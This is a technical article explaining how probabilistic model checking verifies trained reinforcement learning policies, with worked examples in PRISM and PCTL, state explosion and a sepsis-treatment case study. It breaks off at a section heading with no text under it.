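# Verifying reinforcement learning systems with the methods of the Handbook of Model Checking, and where state explosion stops them

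## Reinforcement learning policies and what a model checker does with them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a sequence of decisions by rewarding it for good outcomes. Model checking determines, by exhaustive computation, whether a mathematical model of a system meets a precisely stated requirement. The two fields developed separately, but engineers can combine them when they have trained a controller for a robot, a power grid or a course of medical treatment and want to know, before switching it on, how likely it is to do something it must never do.

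### Agents, rewards and policies

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each step the agent observes the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a standard exercise, a car that has to climb out of a valley. The state is a pair of numbers, the car's position and velocity. The action is a force to the left or right. The reward is −1 for every step until the car reaches the top of the right-hand hill, so a quicker climb scores higher.

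A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. In deep reinforcement learning, the rule is a neural network that takes in the state and outputs an action. Training tries to maximise the expected return by adjusting the network's weights over many attempts. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the expected return in its usual form as E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)]. Here R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The sum is the total discounted reward from one run, and E is its average over all possible runs.

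### From a decision process to a Markov chain

The usual model of such an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Model Checking Probabilistic Systems* (Baier, de Alfaro and colleagues, 2018), a chapter of the Handbook of Model Checking, defines an MDP as a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over the next state. Labels such as "goal" or "collision" mark the states where those facts hold, and each action has a cost or a reward. The probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action.

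Their running example is small enough to work by hand. From a start state the system moves to a decision point, which offers two actions that matter:

- *safe* leads to success with probability 0.3 and back to the start with probability 0.7;
- *risk* leads to success with probability 0.5 and to permanent failure with probability 0.5.

A third action, *wait*, leaves the system where it is. The probability of failure is determined only once a policy fixes how actions are chosen. Under "always *safe*", the system keeps returning to the start until it succeeds, so the probability of failure is 0. Under "always *risk*", it is 0.5. A policy that tosses a fair coin between *safe* and *risk* at each visit to the start succeeds with probability 0.4 on that visit, fails with probability 0.25 and returns to the start with probability 0.35. It therefore eventually fails with probability 0.25 / 0.65,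 or about 0.38.

When the policy makes every choice, the result is the induced Markov chain, which consists only of states and the probabilities of moving between them. Most of what follows concerns computations on this chain.

### Why a high average reward is not enough

Suppose that success in this example gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. Measured from the decision point, "always *risk*" has an average return of 0.5. "Always *safe*" has a return of V, where V = 0.3 + 0.7γ²V, because returning to the start delays the next attempt by two steps. With γ = 0.9, V is about 0.69, and training should favour *safe*. With γ = 0.7, V is about 0.46, so "always *risk*" has the highest possible return, even though it ends in permanent failure half the time.

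Few people would discount that steeply, and an engineer would probably add a penalty for failure. But a penalty only trades collisions off against progress, as Gross (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. It cannot enforce a bound such as "reach the goal without a collision with probability at least 0.99". A large enough penalty may happen to produce a policy that respects the bound, but the score at the end of training is an average over good and bad runs, so someone has to calculate the probability separately.

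In one of Gross's experiments, a taxi on a five-by-five grid must complete two jobs without running out of fuel. Two large language models each wrote the weights of three small policy networks directly, with no training, and all six networks completed both jobs with probability 1. Gross then checked them against a further requirement that, until both jobs are done, the taxi never carries a passenger while it has fewer than 4 units of fuel. Four networks satisfied this requirement, and the other two satisfied it with probability 0.

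Counting correct decisions is also a poor way to tell whether a policy meets a requirement. In another run, one of the language models edited a network to agree more often with the optimal actions for the fuel requirement. The share of states in which the network chose an optimal action rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell from 1 to 0. The count includes states the policy never visits, and one wrong action on the route it does take can be enough to violate the requirement. These are tiny networks in a toy world, but the mechanism does not depend on their size.

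The remaining option is testing, but tests tend to miss rare events, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a violation may be rare and still catastrophic. A policy that has an accident once in 333 runs on average has about a one in twenty chance of completing a thousand test runs without one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add that agents pose their own difficulty, because a policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so small errors can compound over a long run even where each decision looks sound.

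### What goes into a model checker and what comes out

A model checker takes a model and a formula and returns a verdict. The model describes all the states and transitions. For a learned policy, it is an MDP or the induced Markov chain. The formula states the requirement in a temporal logic, a notation for the order of events with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The temporal logics that matter most here are PCTL and LTL. The verdict is yes or no, or it can be a number if the model has probabilities.

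When a model checker finds that a property does not hold, it returns a counterexample, a run of the system that shows the violation. Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, thought it impossible to overestimate the importance of this feature. In *Turing Lecture*, published with Emerson and Sifakis, he remarks that some people use model checking for nothing else. In a probabilistic model, one run may not be enough to show a violation. Suppose the coin-tossing policy above is required to fail with probability at most 0.3. The shortest failing run has probability 0.25, which is within the bound. The next shortest, which returns to the start once before failing, has probability 0.0875. Together their probability is 0.3375, which exceeds the bound, so the counterexample consists of both runs.

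A simulator estimates the probability from sampled runs, while Storm, the model checker in Gross's experiments, computes it numerically on the whole chain, with a small numerical error. The chain is built from the MDP, so the result applies to the MDP. If the real ice is more slippery than the ice in the MDP, even an exact answer for the MDP is wrong for the real lake.

Model checking dates from the early 1980s. Until then, people verified programs by writing proofs by hand, which worked for small programs but hardly at all for large ones. Clarke and Emerson in the United States, and Queille and Sifakis independently in France, proposed describing a system as a finite graph of states and having an algorithm search it. The idea was received coolly at first, and Emerson recalls someone calling it "disorienting". Chip makers later adopted it on a large scale. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis received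 the 2007 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science.

### The Handbook and its schedulers

Clarke later edited the Handbook of Model Checking with Thomas Henzinger, Helmut Veith and Roderick Bloem. Springer published it in 2018. It has more than 1,200 pages and is the field's standard reference. None of its 32 chapters is about reinforcement learning, so researchers who check learned policies take their tools from chapters written with circuits, protocols and programs in mind.

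| Chapters | Subject | Use for a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | Explicit and symbolic search | Visiting or compactly storing very many states |
| 10 and 11 | SAT and SMT solving (solvers for logical and arithmetic constraints) | Finding violations, or proving there are none, by solving constraints |
| 12 | Compositional reasoning | Checking a system part by part |
| 13 | Abstraction and its refinement | Replacing many states by a few groups |
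| 27 | Graph games and reactive synthesis | Computing safe behaviour instead of checking it |
| 28 | Probabilistic systems | MDPs, Markov chains and their probabilities |
| 30 | Hybrid systems | Quantities that vary continuously, such as speed |

Work on verifying reinforcement learning often borrows explicitly from the Handbook. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) cites it when introducing model checking as a way to reason about the safety of reinforcement learning, and its tool connects trained networks to Storm. Marzari and colleagues cite Barrett and Tinelli, who wrote chapter 11, for constraint-based checks. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applies k-induction, a proof technique related to the methods in chapters 10 and 11, to learned controllers for communication networks.

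Chapter 28 transfers most directly because it already covers reinforcement learning policies under another name. Probabilities in an MDP are defined only once something resolves the open choices. Baier and colleagues call this a scheduler and note that others call it a policy or an adversary. Their schedulers are more general than most trained networks. A scheduler's choices may depend on the whole history of a run and may be random, while a typical trained network maps the current state to one action. The chapter calls this special case a simple scheduler. The basic requirements are that the system eventually reaches some state, or avoids one thing until it reaches another. For these, some simple scheduler attains the best possible probability, so memory and randomness do not improve it.

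The chapter's treatment of open choices needs adapting for reinforcement learning. In a communication protocol, nobody controls the open choices, such as which message arrives first, so a requirement holds only if it holds under every scheduler, including the worst one. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes the open choices, and the engineer can pick the policy it follows. The mathematics is the same, but somebody who gives a model checker an MDP without the agent's policy will get an answer about all policies, when they may have wanted to check only that one.

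### One policy, every policy, or a new one

An engineer who has trained a network mostly wants to know how that particular network behaves. COOL-MC starts in the initial state, queries the network for an action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for each new state. The result is the induced Markov chain, on which Storm computes the probability of the event being checked. Gross and colleagues did this for Frozen Lake, a common exercise in which an agent crosses a grid of slippery ice with holes in it and moves as intended only a third of the time. After 100,000 training episodes, their policy still fell into the water with probability 0.18.

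Whether 0.18 is a bad result depends on the best any policy could do, which has to be computed separately on the MDP with its choices left open. Gross's later paper gives 0.822 as the maximum probability of reaching the goal on practically the same lake, so every policy fails to reach it with probability at least 0.178. The trained policy was therefore about as good as possible, and more training would have gained almost nothing. No policy could meet a requirement of 0.9, and it is better to learn that before training.

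Bounds over all policies can also make it unnecessary to check a particular one. In the safe-or-risk example, the probability of failure is between 0 and 0.5 depending on the policy, so every policy meets a requirement of "at most 0.6", including a half-trained one that still explores at random. Only some policies meet a requirement of "at most 0.1", so in that case the particular network has to be checked.

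Sometimes the aim is to construct a safe policy. Computing the best probability of success almost gives one, because the model checker can record an action in each state that attains the best value. Storm can extract policies this way, and Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) include the step in their tutorial, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*. However, Baier and colleagues point out that a policy can choose only actions that attain the best value and still fail, as the action *wait* illustrates. From the decision point, always playing *safe* achieves success with probability 1. Success is still attainable with probability 1 after waiting, so *wait* looks as good as *safe*, but a policy that picks *wait* every time never succeeds. The extraction must therefore also ensure that the chosen actions make progress toward success.

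Such a policy is the best one for the requirement, but it doesn't account for speed, cost or anything else the reward was meant to encourage. This is why researchers are interested in combining model checking with reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues alternate training with checking until the requirement holds. Another approach uses a shield, a component computed from the model that blocks unsafe actions while the agent continues to pursue its reward.

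The choice between these computations often depends on the size of the MDP. The case study *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) could analyse both the full MDP of intensive-care treatment and a trained policy, because that MDP is small. It notes that the full analysis becomes intractable in larger environments. A single policy usually reaches only some of the states, so its Markov chain may fit in memory even when the full MDP does not.

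### State explosion

Models become too large because their states multiply. A state assigns a value to every variable, so a model with n yes-or-no variables can have 2ⁿ states. That is about a thousand for 10 variables, a million for 20 and a billion for 30. Similarly, n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. This growth is called state explosion. Clarke, in *Model Checking*, calls it the main disadvantage of the method, and in the Turing lecture he adds that, on a standard assumption of complexity theory, no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. According to Baier and colleagues, probabilities make the problem worse because the checker must solve systems of linear inequalities over the states as well as search the graph. The car in the valley has infinitely many states because its position and velocity are real numbers. Dividing each into 100 intervals gives 10,000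 combinations, and a second car on the same track would raise that to 100 million.

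## Writing the environment model and the requirement

Before running a model checker, an engineer decides which quantities the model describes, how finely it divides them, and where its probabilities come from. These decisions largely determine the number of states, and they also determine what the verdict is about. The wording of the requirement affects what the verdict is about too, because a formula can differ from what its author meant in ways that are easy to miss.

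### A small model in the PRISM language

PRISM is a model checker with its own modelling language, which Storm can also read. A program in this language declares variables and gives rules for changing them, and the model checker generates the states from the rules. The safe-or-risk example takes about twenty lines:

```
mdp

const double p = 0.5;

module agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [go]   s=0  -> (s'=1);
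  [wait] s=1  -> (s'=1);
  [safe] s=1  -> 0.3:(s'=2) + 0.7:(s'=0);
  [risk] s=1  -> p:(s'=2) + 1-p:(s'=3);
  [done] s>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "success" = s=2;
label "fail"    = s=3;

rewards "steps"
  [go]   true : 1;   [wait] true : 1;
  [safe] true : 1;   [risk] true : 1;
endrewards
```

The module has one variable, s, which starts at 0 and can be 0 (start), 1 (decision point), 2 (success) or 3 (failure). Each line that starts with square brackets is a command, made up of an action name, a guard that determines in which states the action is available, and the possible results with their probabilities. In the results, s' is the value of s after the step. The *safe* command is available when s is 1, and it sets s to 2 with probability 0.3 and to 0 with probability 0.7. Three commands have the guard s=1, so the agent can choose from three actions at the decision point.

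The *done* command keeps a finished run where it is. Without it, states 2 and 3 would have no available command, and PRISM would add a self-loop to each and print a warning. The warning matters because a guard that is too narrow can also leave other states without a command. The agent then gets stuck in the middle of its task and cannot collide with anything, so the model may understate the risk of collision.

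The labels name sets of states for use in requirements, and the rewards block counts one step for each action until the run ends. The constant p is the chance that a risky move succeeds. An engineer can leave p unset and have PRISM compute the answer for a series of values. Larger models have several modules, perhaps one for a robot and one for a door. Commands in different modules that share an action name execute together.

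The first line of the program is easy to get wrong. If it were `dtmc` instead of `mdp`, the program would describe a Markov chain, and where guards overlap, PRISM would pick one of the commands at random with equal probability. It would then report that the agent fails with probability 0.38, whatever the trained network does.

### Choosing the states

A variable belongs in the model if it affects what happens next, if the requirement mentions it, or if the policy reads it. Any other variable only adds states. Volk and colleagues choose variables this way for a children's board game in which the players throw a die and try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. They leave out the number of players, because the players cooperate and can be treated as one. They also leave out the contents of the fruit basket, which can be worked out from the fruit left on the trees. The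 remaining variables are the fruit on each tree, the raven's distance and the last throw, which give 22,469 states for the full game.

Omitting a variable that affects the next step is a worse error than keeping a useless one, and the model checker cannot detect the omission. If the model of a drone includes its position but not its speed, the probability of overshooting the landing pad has to be an average over fast and slow approaches, which is wrong for both. If the next step also depends on earlier ones, the model can record the relevant history in an extra variable, but this adds states.

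PRISM's variables are whole numbers or true-or-false values, apart from the clocks in its real-time models, so the engineer has to divide continuous quantities into discrete values. This can go wrong without any error message. Suppose a model divides a track into cells 2 centimetres wide, and a slow car covers half a centimetre per step. If the model rounds each new position to the nearest cell, the car never leaves its cell, and the model checker will prove that it cannot hit the wall. Moving the car to the next cell with probability 0.25 gets the average speed right but adds randomness that the real car doesn't have. Abstraction is based on a safer construction, which includes every cell that the car could reach from anywhere in its present one.

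The policy's inputs may differ from the model's variables. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, the PRISM model represents each patient condition only as a number, while the network takes 47 clinical measurements as input. COOL-MC looks up the measurements for each state before it queries the network. Writing all 47 as PRISM variables produced files of several gigabytes, and the model checkers ran out of memory before they had loaded them. Any such mapping from states to inputs must match the training set-up exactly, including the order and scaling of the inputs. A network trained on blood pressures scaled to lie between 0 and 1 will still output an action if it receives them in millimetres of mercury, but the model checker will then compute a probability for a different policy from the one intended for use.

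The model may also contain facts that the policy cannot observe. This causes no difficulty for one fixed network, which chooses actions using only what it observes. Bounds over all policies, however, become too loose, because they include policies that use the hidden facts. In an example from the PRISM manual, a hidden number is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent has one guess. Its best guess is 3, which is right with probability 0.6. An ordinary MDP, in which the number is visible, gives a maximum of 1. A partially observable MDP restricts policies to what the agent can observe. No algorithm can solve all problems of this kind, as Volk and colleagues note, so tools compute bounds on the best probability instead.

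### Where the probabilities come from

Some probabilities are known by design, such as those of a fair die, a protocol that tosses a coin to decide which device sends first, or a simulated lake whose source code makes the agent slip two times out of three. Most others are estimates. In a short section of the Handbook, Baier and colleagues warn that the usefulness and precision of the results "crucially depend on the adequacy of the model", and on the probability values in particular. Modelling languages help an engineer describe a system's components and their interactions, but not choose the probabilities, which is a task for statistics.

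Probabilities in the model are usually estimated as proportions. If 50 patients in a given condition received a certain treatment and 10 of them died, the estimated probability of death is 0.2, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.31. Entering only 0.2 in the model leaves out this interval, and the model checker treats the number as exact.

Baier and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to repeat the computation with different values and see which of them matter. The other is to write an unknown probability as an open choice between several distributions, so that the minimum and maximum over all choices cover every mixture of them. The second remedy works well for an induced Markov chain, which has no other choices. But in an MDP where the agent chooses the actions, maximizing over all choices would treat the unknown probabilities as if the agent could choose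 them too.

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number, and allows any probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. The model checker optimises separately over the agent's policies and over the unknown probabilities, which it can resolve in the agent's favour or against it. In an example from the PRISM manual, a robot can take a slow route that succeeds with probability 0.8 or a fast route that succeeds with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The best policy takes the slow route in the worst case and succeeds with probability 0.8, and takes the fast route in the best case and succeeds with probability 0.9. If a trained policy always takes the fast route, its probability of success is somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9, so the model doesn't determine whether it meets a requirement of 0.8.

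Small ranges in the transition probabilities can have large effects when a run passes through them many times. In the orchard game, players who choose well win with probability 0.6314 if the die is fair. Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of each face, 1/6, by the range from 5/36 to 7/36. The best achievable probability of winning then lies between 0.4315 and 0.7961. This range is 0.36 wide, although the range for each face is less than 0.06 wide, partly because a game lasts more than 20 throws on average. Part of the width also comes from the definition of an interval MDP, which allows the die's bias to differ from one position to the next. A single die with a fixed bias would probably give a narrower range.

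### A worked case: sepsis treatment

The sepsis study shows what a model checker can contribute when all the probabilities are estimates. Sepsis is the body's runaway reaction to an infection, and doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. ICU-Sepsis, an existing benchmark, turns the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients into an MDP that groups patient conditions into 716 states. Each treatment has five dose levels, including none, which gives 25 combinations as actions. An extra start state leads to each of the others with a probability equal to the share of patients who arrived in that condition, so a probability computed at the start state is an average over all admissions. A run ends in survival or death, judged 90 days later.

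Across all policies, the model's probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. In this model, the choice of treatment therefore changes the probability of survival by at most 24 percentage points, and about one patient in eight dies even under the best policy. The study also labelled the states in the top quarter of the SOFA score, a standard measure of organ failure.

| Event | Lowest over all policies | Highest over all policies |
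|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever entering a high-SOFA state | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Entering a state with both high SOFA and high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |

A neural network then learned to treat these simulated patients, first by imitating the optimal policy that Storm had extracted from the MDP and then through 25,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. During those episodes, a shield replaced every non-optimal action with an optimal one. Under the finished policy, patients survive with probability 0.8751, the highest possible value. This is expected after such training and gives little evidence of what reinforcement learning would have achieved alone. The analysis of the policy's behaviour is more informative. About 22% of patients survive without the policy ever treating them, 54% receive the maximum dose of fluids without vasopressors at some point,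 and 10% receive the maximum dose of both.

The study removed one of the network's inputs at a time and recomputed the probability of survival. The largest drop by far came from removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours. A different test, which shuffles an input's values between states and counts how often the chosen action changes, ranked the same input first in 93.4% of states. The network may therefore have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. The evidence is not conclusive, because the network only had to tell 716 fixed sets of measurements apart and could have used any input that separates them well. Relying on the last dose does no harm in the model, because past doses and the patient's condition go together in the data, but they may not in a hospital with other dosing habits.

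The figure 0.8751 is not a clinical guarantee. The records date from 2001 to 2012 and reflect the practice of those years. Grouping patients into 716 conditions discards differences that a doctor would notice. Doctors chose the treatments in the records, often giving higher doses to sicker patients, so a treatment can look harmful or helpful for reasons that the 47 measurements don't capture. A maximum over estimated probabilities also tends to be too high, because it favours actions whose results happened to look good in the sample. Although the computation is precise to four digits, the survival rate of real patients under this policy might differ in the first. The ICU-Sepsis paper says that nobody should use the model to guide medical practice.

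### Stating a requirement in PCTL

PCTL has two kinds of formula. A state formula is true or false in a state, and a path formula is true or false of a run. These are the path formulas that engineers need most, in the notation that PRISM and Storm share:

| Formula | True of a run if |
|---|---|
| `X a` | a holds in the next state |
| `a U b` | b holds at some point, and a holds in every state before it |
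| `F b` | b holds at some point (short for `true U b`) |
| `G a` | a holds in every state |
| `F<=k b` | b holds within k steps |

Storm can also bound an accumulated quantity such as energy. The formula `F{"energy"}<=20 "goal"` is true of a run that reaches the goal using at most 20 units of energy. The operator P turns a path formula into a state formula by setting a bound on its probability. For example, `P>=0.99 [ F "goal" ]` requires the probability of reaching the goal to be at least 0.99, and in an MDP this must hold under every policy. `P=?` returns the probability itself, and `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` return its minimum and maximum over all policies.

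With these pieces, three common requirements for a robot translate as follows.

- "Reach the goal without a collision on the way, with probability at least 0.99" becomes `P>=0.99 [ !"collision" U "goal" ]`, where the exclamation mark means "not".
- "Arrive within 50 steps with probability at least 0.9" becomes `P>=0.9 [ F<=50 "goal" ]`.
- "Whenever the battery is low, get back to the base within 10 steps with probability at least 0.95" becomes `P>=1 [ G ("low" => P>=0.95 [ F<=10 "base" ]) ]`. The inner P formula is true or false in each state, so the outer one can refer to it like a label.

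A requirement can hold with probability 1 and still fail on a possible run. In the safe-or-risk example, "always *safe*" succeeds with probability 1, although a run in which every attempt fails is possible and has probability 0. Similarly, a policy can meet a bound on average energy use and exceed that bound on some runs. A policy that uses 10 units of energy on 90% of runs and 100 units on the rest averages 19 units. It meets `R{"energy"}<=20 [ F "goal" ]`, which limits the average to 20, but one run in ten uses five times that amount.

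A bound on the number of steps can require a policy to have memory. Suppose that the safe-or-risk agent must succeed within four steps, which is enough for two attempts. "Always *safe*" succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, and "always *risk*" with probability 0.5. Playing *safe* first and *risk* on the last attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A network whose only input is the state s cannot follow this policy, because its input is the same at both attempts. It also needs the number of remaining steps as an input.

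### LTL and the automaton that runs alongside the model

PCTL allows only one temporal operator inside each P, which is too few to require that a robot pick up a parcel and later deliver it, with probability at least 0.8 for the whole sequence. That requirement nests one F inside another, `P>=0.8 [ F ("pickup" & F "deliver") ]`, and the formula inside the P belongs to LTL. Adding a second P makes the formula valid PCTL but changes its meaning. The formula `P>=0.8 [ F ("pickup" & P>=0.8 [ F "deliver" ]) ]` is true if the robot has a 0.8 chance of reaching a pickup from which delivery has a 0.8 chance, so the whole sequence may succeed in only 64% of runs. LTL can also describe behaviour that never ends, such as `G F "charge"`, which means that the robot recharges infinitely often. Baier and colleagues consider requirements written in plain language perhaps easier to translate into LTL, but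 PCTL takes less computation to check.

To check an LTL formula, the model checker first translates it into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads a run step by step and tracks its progress toward meeting the requirement. In the safe-or-risk example, Baier and colleagues require that at some point the agent waits and takes the risk immediately afterwards. The automaton for this requirement has three states. It starts in q0, moves to q1 when the agent waits, and moves from q1 to q2 if the next action is *risk*. Another *wait* keeps it in q1, and any other action sends it back to q0. Once in q2, it stays there.

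A Rabin automaton also has a list of pairs (L, K), where L and K are sets of its states. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits L only finitely often and K infinitely often. The example has one pair, with L empty and K containing only q2. For "recharge again and again", K would contain a state that the automaton enters at each recharge. For "errors eventually stop", L would contain a state that it enters at each error.

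The model checker then builds the product of the MDP and the automaton, in which each state is a pair such as (s=1, q0). Waiting in that state leads to (s=1, q1), and taking the risk from there leads to success or failure, each paired with q2. Because the automaton is deterministic, it has exactly one next state for each step, so it adds no choices and changes no probabilities. The model checker then finds the groups of product states in which a run can stay forever and be accepted, and computes the maximum probability of reaching one of them. Here that maximum is 1, since the agent can wait once and then take the risk.

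A trained network may be unable to achieve this maximum. If its only input is s, it takes the same action every time it is at the decision point, so the agent never waits and then takes the risk, and the probability is 0. With the automaton's state as an additional input, the network could reach 1.

### Training towards a temporal requirement

Training uses rewards, so an engineer who wants a policy to satisfy a formula must express the formula as a reward. If the requirement is to reach a goal without a collision, the engineer can give a reward of 1 at the goal, end the run at a collision, and leave rewards undiscounted. The expected return then equals the probability of meeting the requirement, so a policy that maximises the return also maximises that probability.

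A probability bound combined with another aim is harder to express. Suppose that the safe-or-risk agent should finish in as few steps as possible while failing with probability at most 0.1. "Always *risk*" takes 2 steps and fails half the time, while "always *safe*" never fails and takes 6.67 steps on average. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 for each step and c for a failure, its average penalty is 2 + 0.5c under "always *risk*" and 6.67 under "always *safe*", so *risk* is better when c is below 9.33 and *safe* is better when c is above it. The policy that the engineer wants chooses *risk* with probability of about 0.07 at each visit, fails with probability 0.1 and takes 5.7 steps on average. No value of c makes it the single best policy, because at c = 9.33 every mixture has the same average penalty, and at any other value either "always *risk*" or "always *safe*" is better. PRISM and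 Storm can compute such trade-offs directly on an MDP. In PRISM's notation the query is `multi(R{"steps"}min=? [ C ], P<=0.1 [ F "fail" ])`, where C is the total number of steps.

For requirements about the order of events, the automaton can help with training as well as checking. It runs alongside the environment, its state becomes part of the network's input, and the agent earns rewards when the automaton makes progress. The position paper *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) surveys this work and presents formal specifications as a promising replacement for hand-tuned rewards. It also notes that learning from LTL objectives is intractable in general. Learning from ω-regular objectives, the wider class that Rabin automata can express, must then be intractable in general too.

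The difficulty arises even in an environment with only two states. An agent must stay safe forever and must press one of two buttons at every step. One button is harmless, and the other causes an accident with probability ε at each press. Always pressing the harmless button satisfies the requirement with probability 1, while always pressing the other satisfies it with probability 0, however small ε is, because an accident eventually happens. The agent needs on the order of 1/ε trials to tell the buttons apart, and ε can be arbitrarily small, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough.

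This rules out a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which gives a number of samples, depending only on the size of the problem and the accuracy wanted, after which the learned policy is almost optimal with high probability. Such a guarantee is possible again if the engineer knows a lower bound on ε. It is also possible if the requirement covers only a fixed number of steps k, because the wrong button then lowers the probability of meeting the requirement by at most kε. Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of 0.99 and ε equal to one in a million, the wrong button lowers the discounted value by only about 0.0001, so an agent that cannot tell the buttons apart is still almost optimal.

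Delgrange argues for temporal logics with built-in discounting. He describes them as PAC-learnable while keeping much of LTL's expressive power, and says that reinforcement learning researchers have largely overlooked them. However, discounting changes the objective, because an accident at step 1,000 counts less than one ten-thousandth as much as one at the start. It therefore seems sensible to train on the discounted objective but check the finished policy against the original formula, if there is a model to check it on.

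### Common faults in formulas

The formula `!"collision" U "goal"` doesn't restrict what happens after the robot reaches the goal. Suppose a robot delivers its load without a collision with probability 0.99, and then hits something on the way back in one out of five of those runs. The formula has probability 0.99, while `(F "goal") & (G !"collision")` has probability 0.79. Either may be the right requirement, depending on whether the task includes the way back. COOL-MC makes collisions on the way back easier to miss because it doesn't explore states that are irrelevant to the formula. The Markov chain it builds for the until formula may leave out the return journey, so an engineer who changes the formula should rebuild the chain.

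Other formulas hold regardless of whether the system behaves well. Baier and colleagues note that `P>=0` and `P<=1` are always true, but few people would write them. It is easier to write a requirement about low batteries for a model in which the battery never runs low, or to define "collision" by a condition that no state meets. An agent that always waits at the decision point satisfies any limit on failures. It helps to compute `P=? [ F "low" ]` alongside the battery requirement, and the probability of finishing the task alongside every safety requirement. In a mild case of this problem, the sepsis study reports that the policy reaches a state in which past dosing is the most important input with probability 1. This result adds almost nothing because 93.4% of all states are of this kind.

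A verdict can also depend on where the runs begin. PRISM normally computes a value for every state but reports only the one for the initial state. If that state represents a mixture of cases, the reported value is an average. A survival probability of 0.875 could mean that all patients have roughly that chance, or that 95% of them have a chance of 0.9 and the rest a chance of 0.4. The query `filter(min, P=? [ F "survived" ], "admitted")` returns the lowest value among the states labelled "admitted". For a trained network, the induced chain contains only states that the policy can reach from the chosen start, so if the robot may also start in another corner of the room, the model checker has to explore the chain from there as well.

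## Computing the exact answer for a trained policy

Given the model and the requirement, a program builds the Markov chain induced by the trained policy, and a model checker solves a system of equations for the probability that the policy meets the requirement. The model checker reports this probability to many digits, but the most common method for solving the equations can stop long before those digits are correct.

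### Building the chain state by state

COOL-MC, the tool by Gross and colleagues, builds the chain directly, without first building the whole MDP:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
2. Take a state off the list and query the network for its action there.
3. Look up that action in the MDP, and record each state it can lead to, with the probability.
4. Put those states on the list, except any that were on it before.
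5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

Suppose a network for the safe-or-risk example always plays *safe*. The start leads to the decision point, where *safe* leads to success or back to the start, which is already in the chain. Success leads only to itself, so the list is empty and the chain has three states. Failure isn't one of them, so its probability is 0 and doesn't need to be calculated.

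The procedure uses only the network's outputs, so it works for any number of layers and neurons. But the action must depend only on the current state, and the number of reachable states must be finite.

A network has one output for every action, and its highest output may belong to an action that is unavailable in the current state. In that case, Gross explains, COOL-MC takes the first available action in alphabetical order. The model checker's result therefore applies to the network together with this rule. If the software on the real machine instead picks the available action with the highest output, it runs a different policy from the one the model checker examined.

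### Policies that choose at random

Some training methods produce a network that outputs a probability for each action. The chain then needs every action with a positive probability. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, weight the transitions accordingly:

P(s, t) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, t)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and P(s, a, t) is the probability that a leads from s to state t. The coin-tossing policy from before picks *safe* and *risk* with probability 0.5 each, so the process moves from the decision point to failure with probability 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25 and back to the start with probability 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35.

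The original COOL-MC followed only the policy's most likely action in each state, which gives a smaller chain but can miss possible failures. A policy that plays *safe* 99% of the time appears perfectly safe in this chain, but it fails with probability 0.016. Gross and Spieker found a more extreme case in a simplified version of the video game Crazy Climber, where the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The probability of an eventual collision was 0 along the most likely actions and 1 for the policy as trained. The requirement had no time limit, so even a small recurring chance of collision would make an eventual collision certain. In their other two games, the two methods gave the same probabilities. Engineers often turn off the policy's randomness after training, and the chain of most likely actions is then the right one to check.

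### The equations

Let x(s) be the probability of eventually reaching a target, such as a collision, from state s. In a Markov chain, x(s) is 1 if s is a target state and 0 if no path leads from s to a target. In every other state, it is the average over the possible next states:

x(s) = Σₜ P(s, t) · x(t)

For the even mixture, let x₀ be the probability of failure from the start and x₁ the probability from the decision point. The start always leads to the decision point, so x₀ = x₁. The other equation is x₁ = 0.25 + 0.35x₀, so both probabilities are 0.25 / 0.65, or about 0.385.

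The rule about zeros is essential because success leads only to itself, so its averaging equation is x₂ = x₂, which every number satisfies. With x₂ = 1, the equations would give a failure probability of 1 from the initial state.

To find the highest probability over all policies, the model checker takes the best action in each state:

x(s) = maxₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · x(t)

In the example, this gives x₁ = max(x₁, 0.7x₀, 0.5), where the three terms belong to *wait*, *safe* and *risk*. Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves the equation, because waiting leaves the value unchanged. The true probability is always the smallest solution, here 0.5. For the lowest probability over all policies, a minimum replaces the maximum, and the answer is 0.

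### Finding the zeros and ones first

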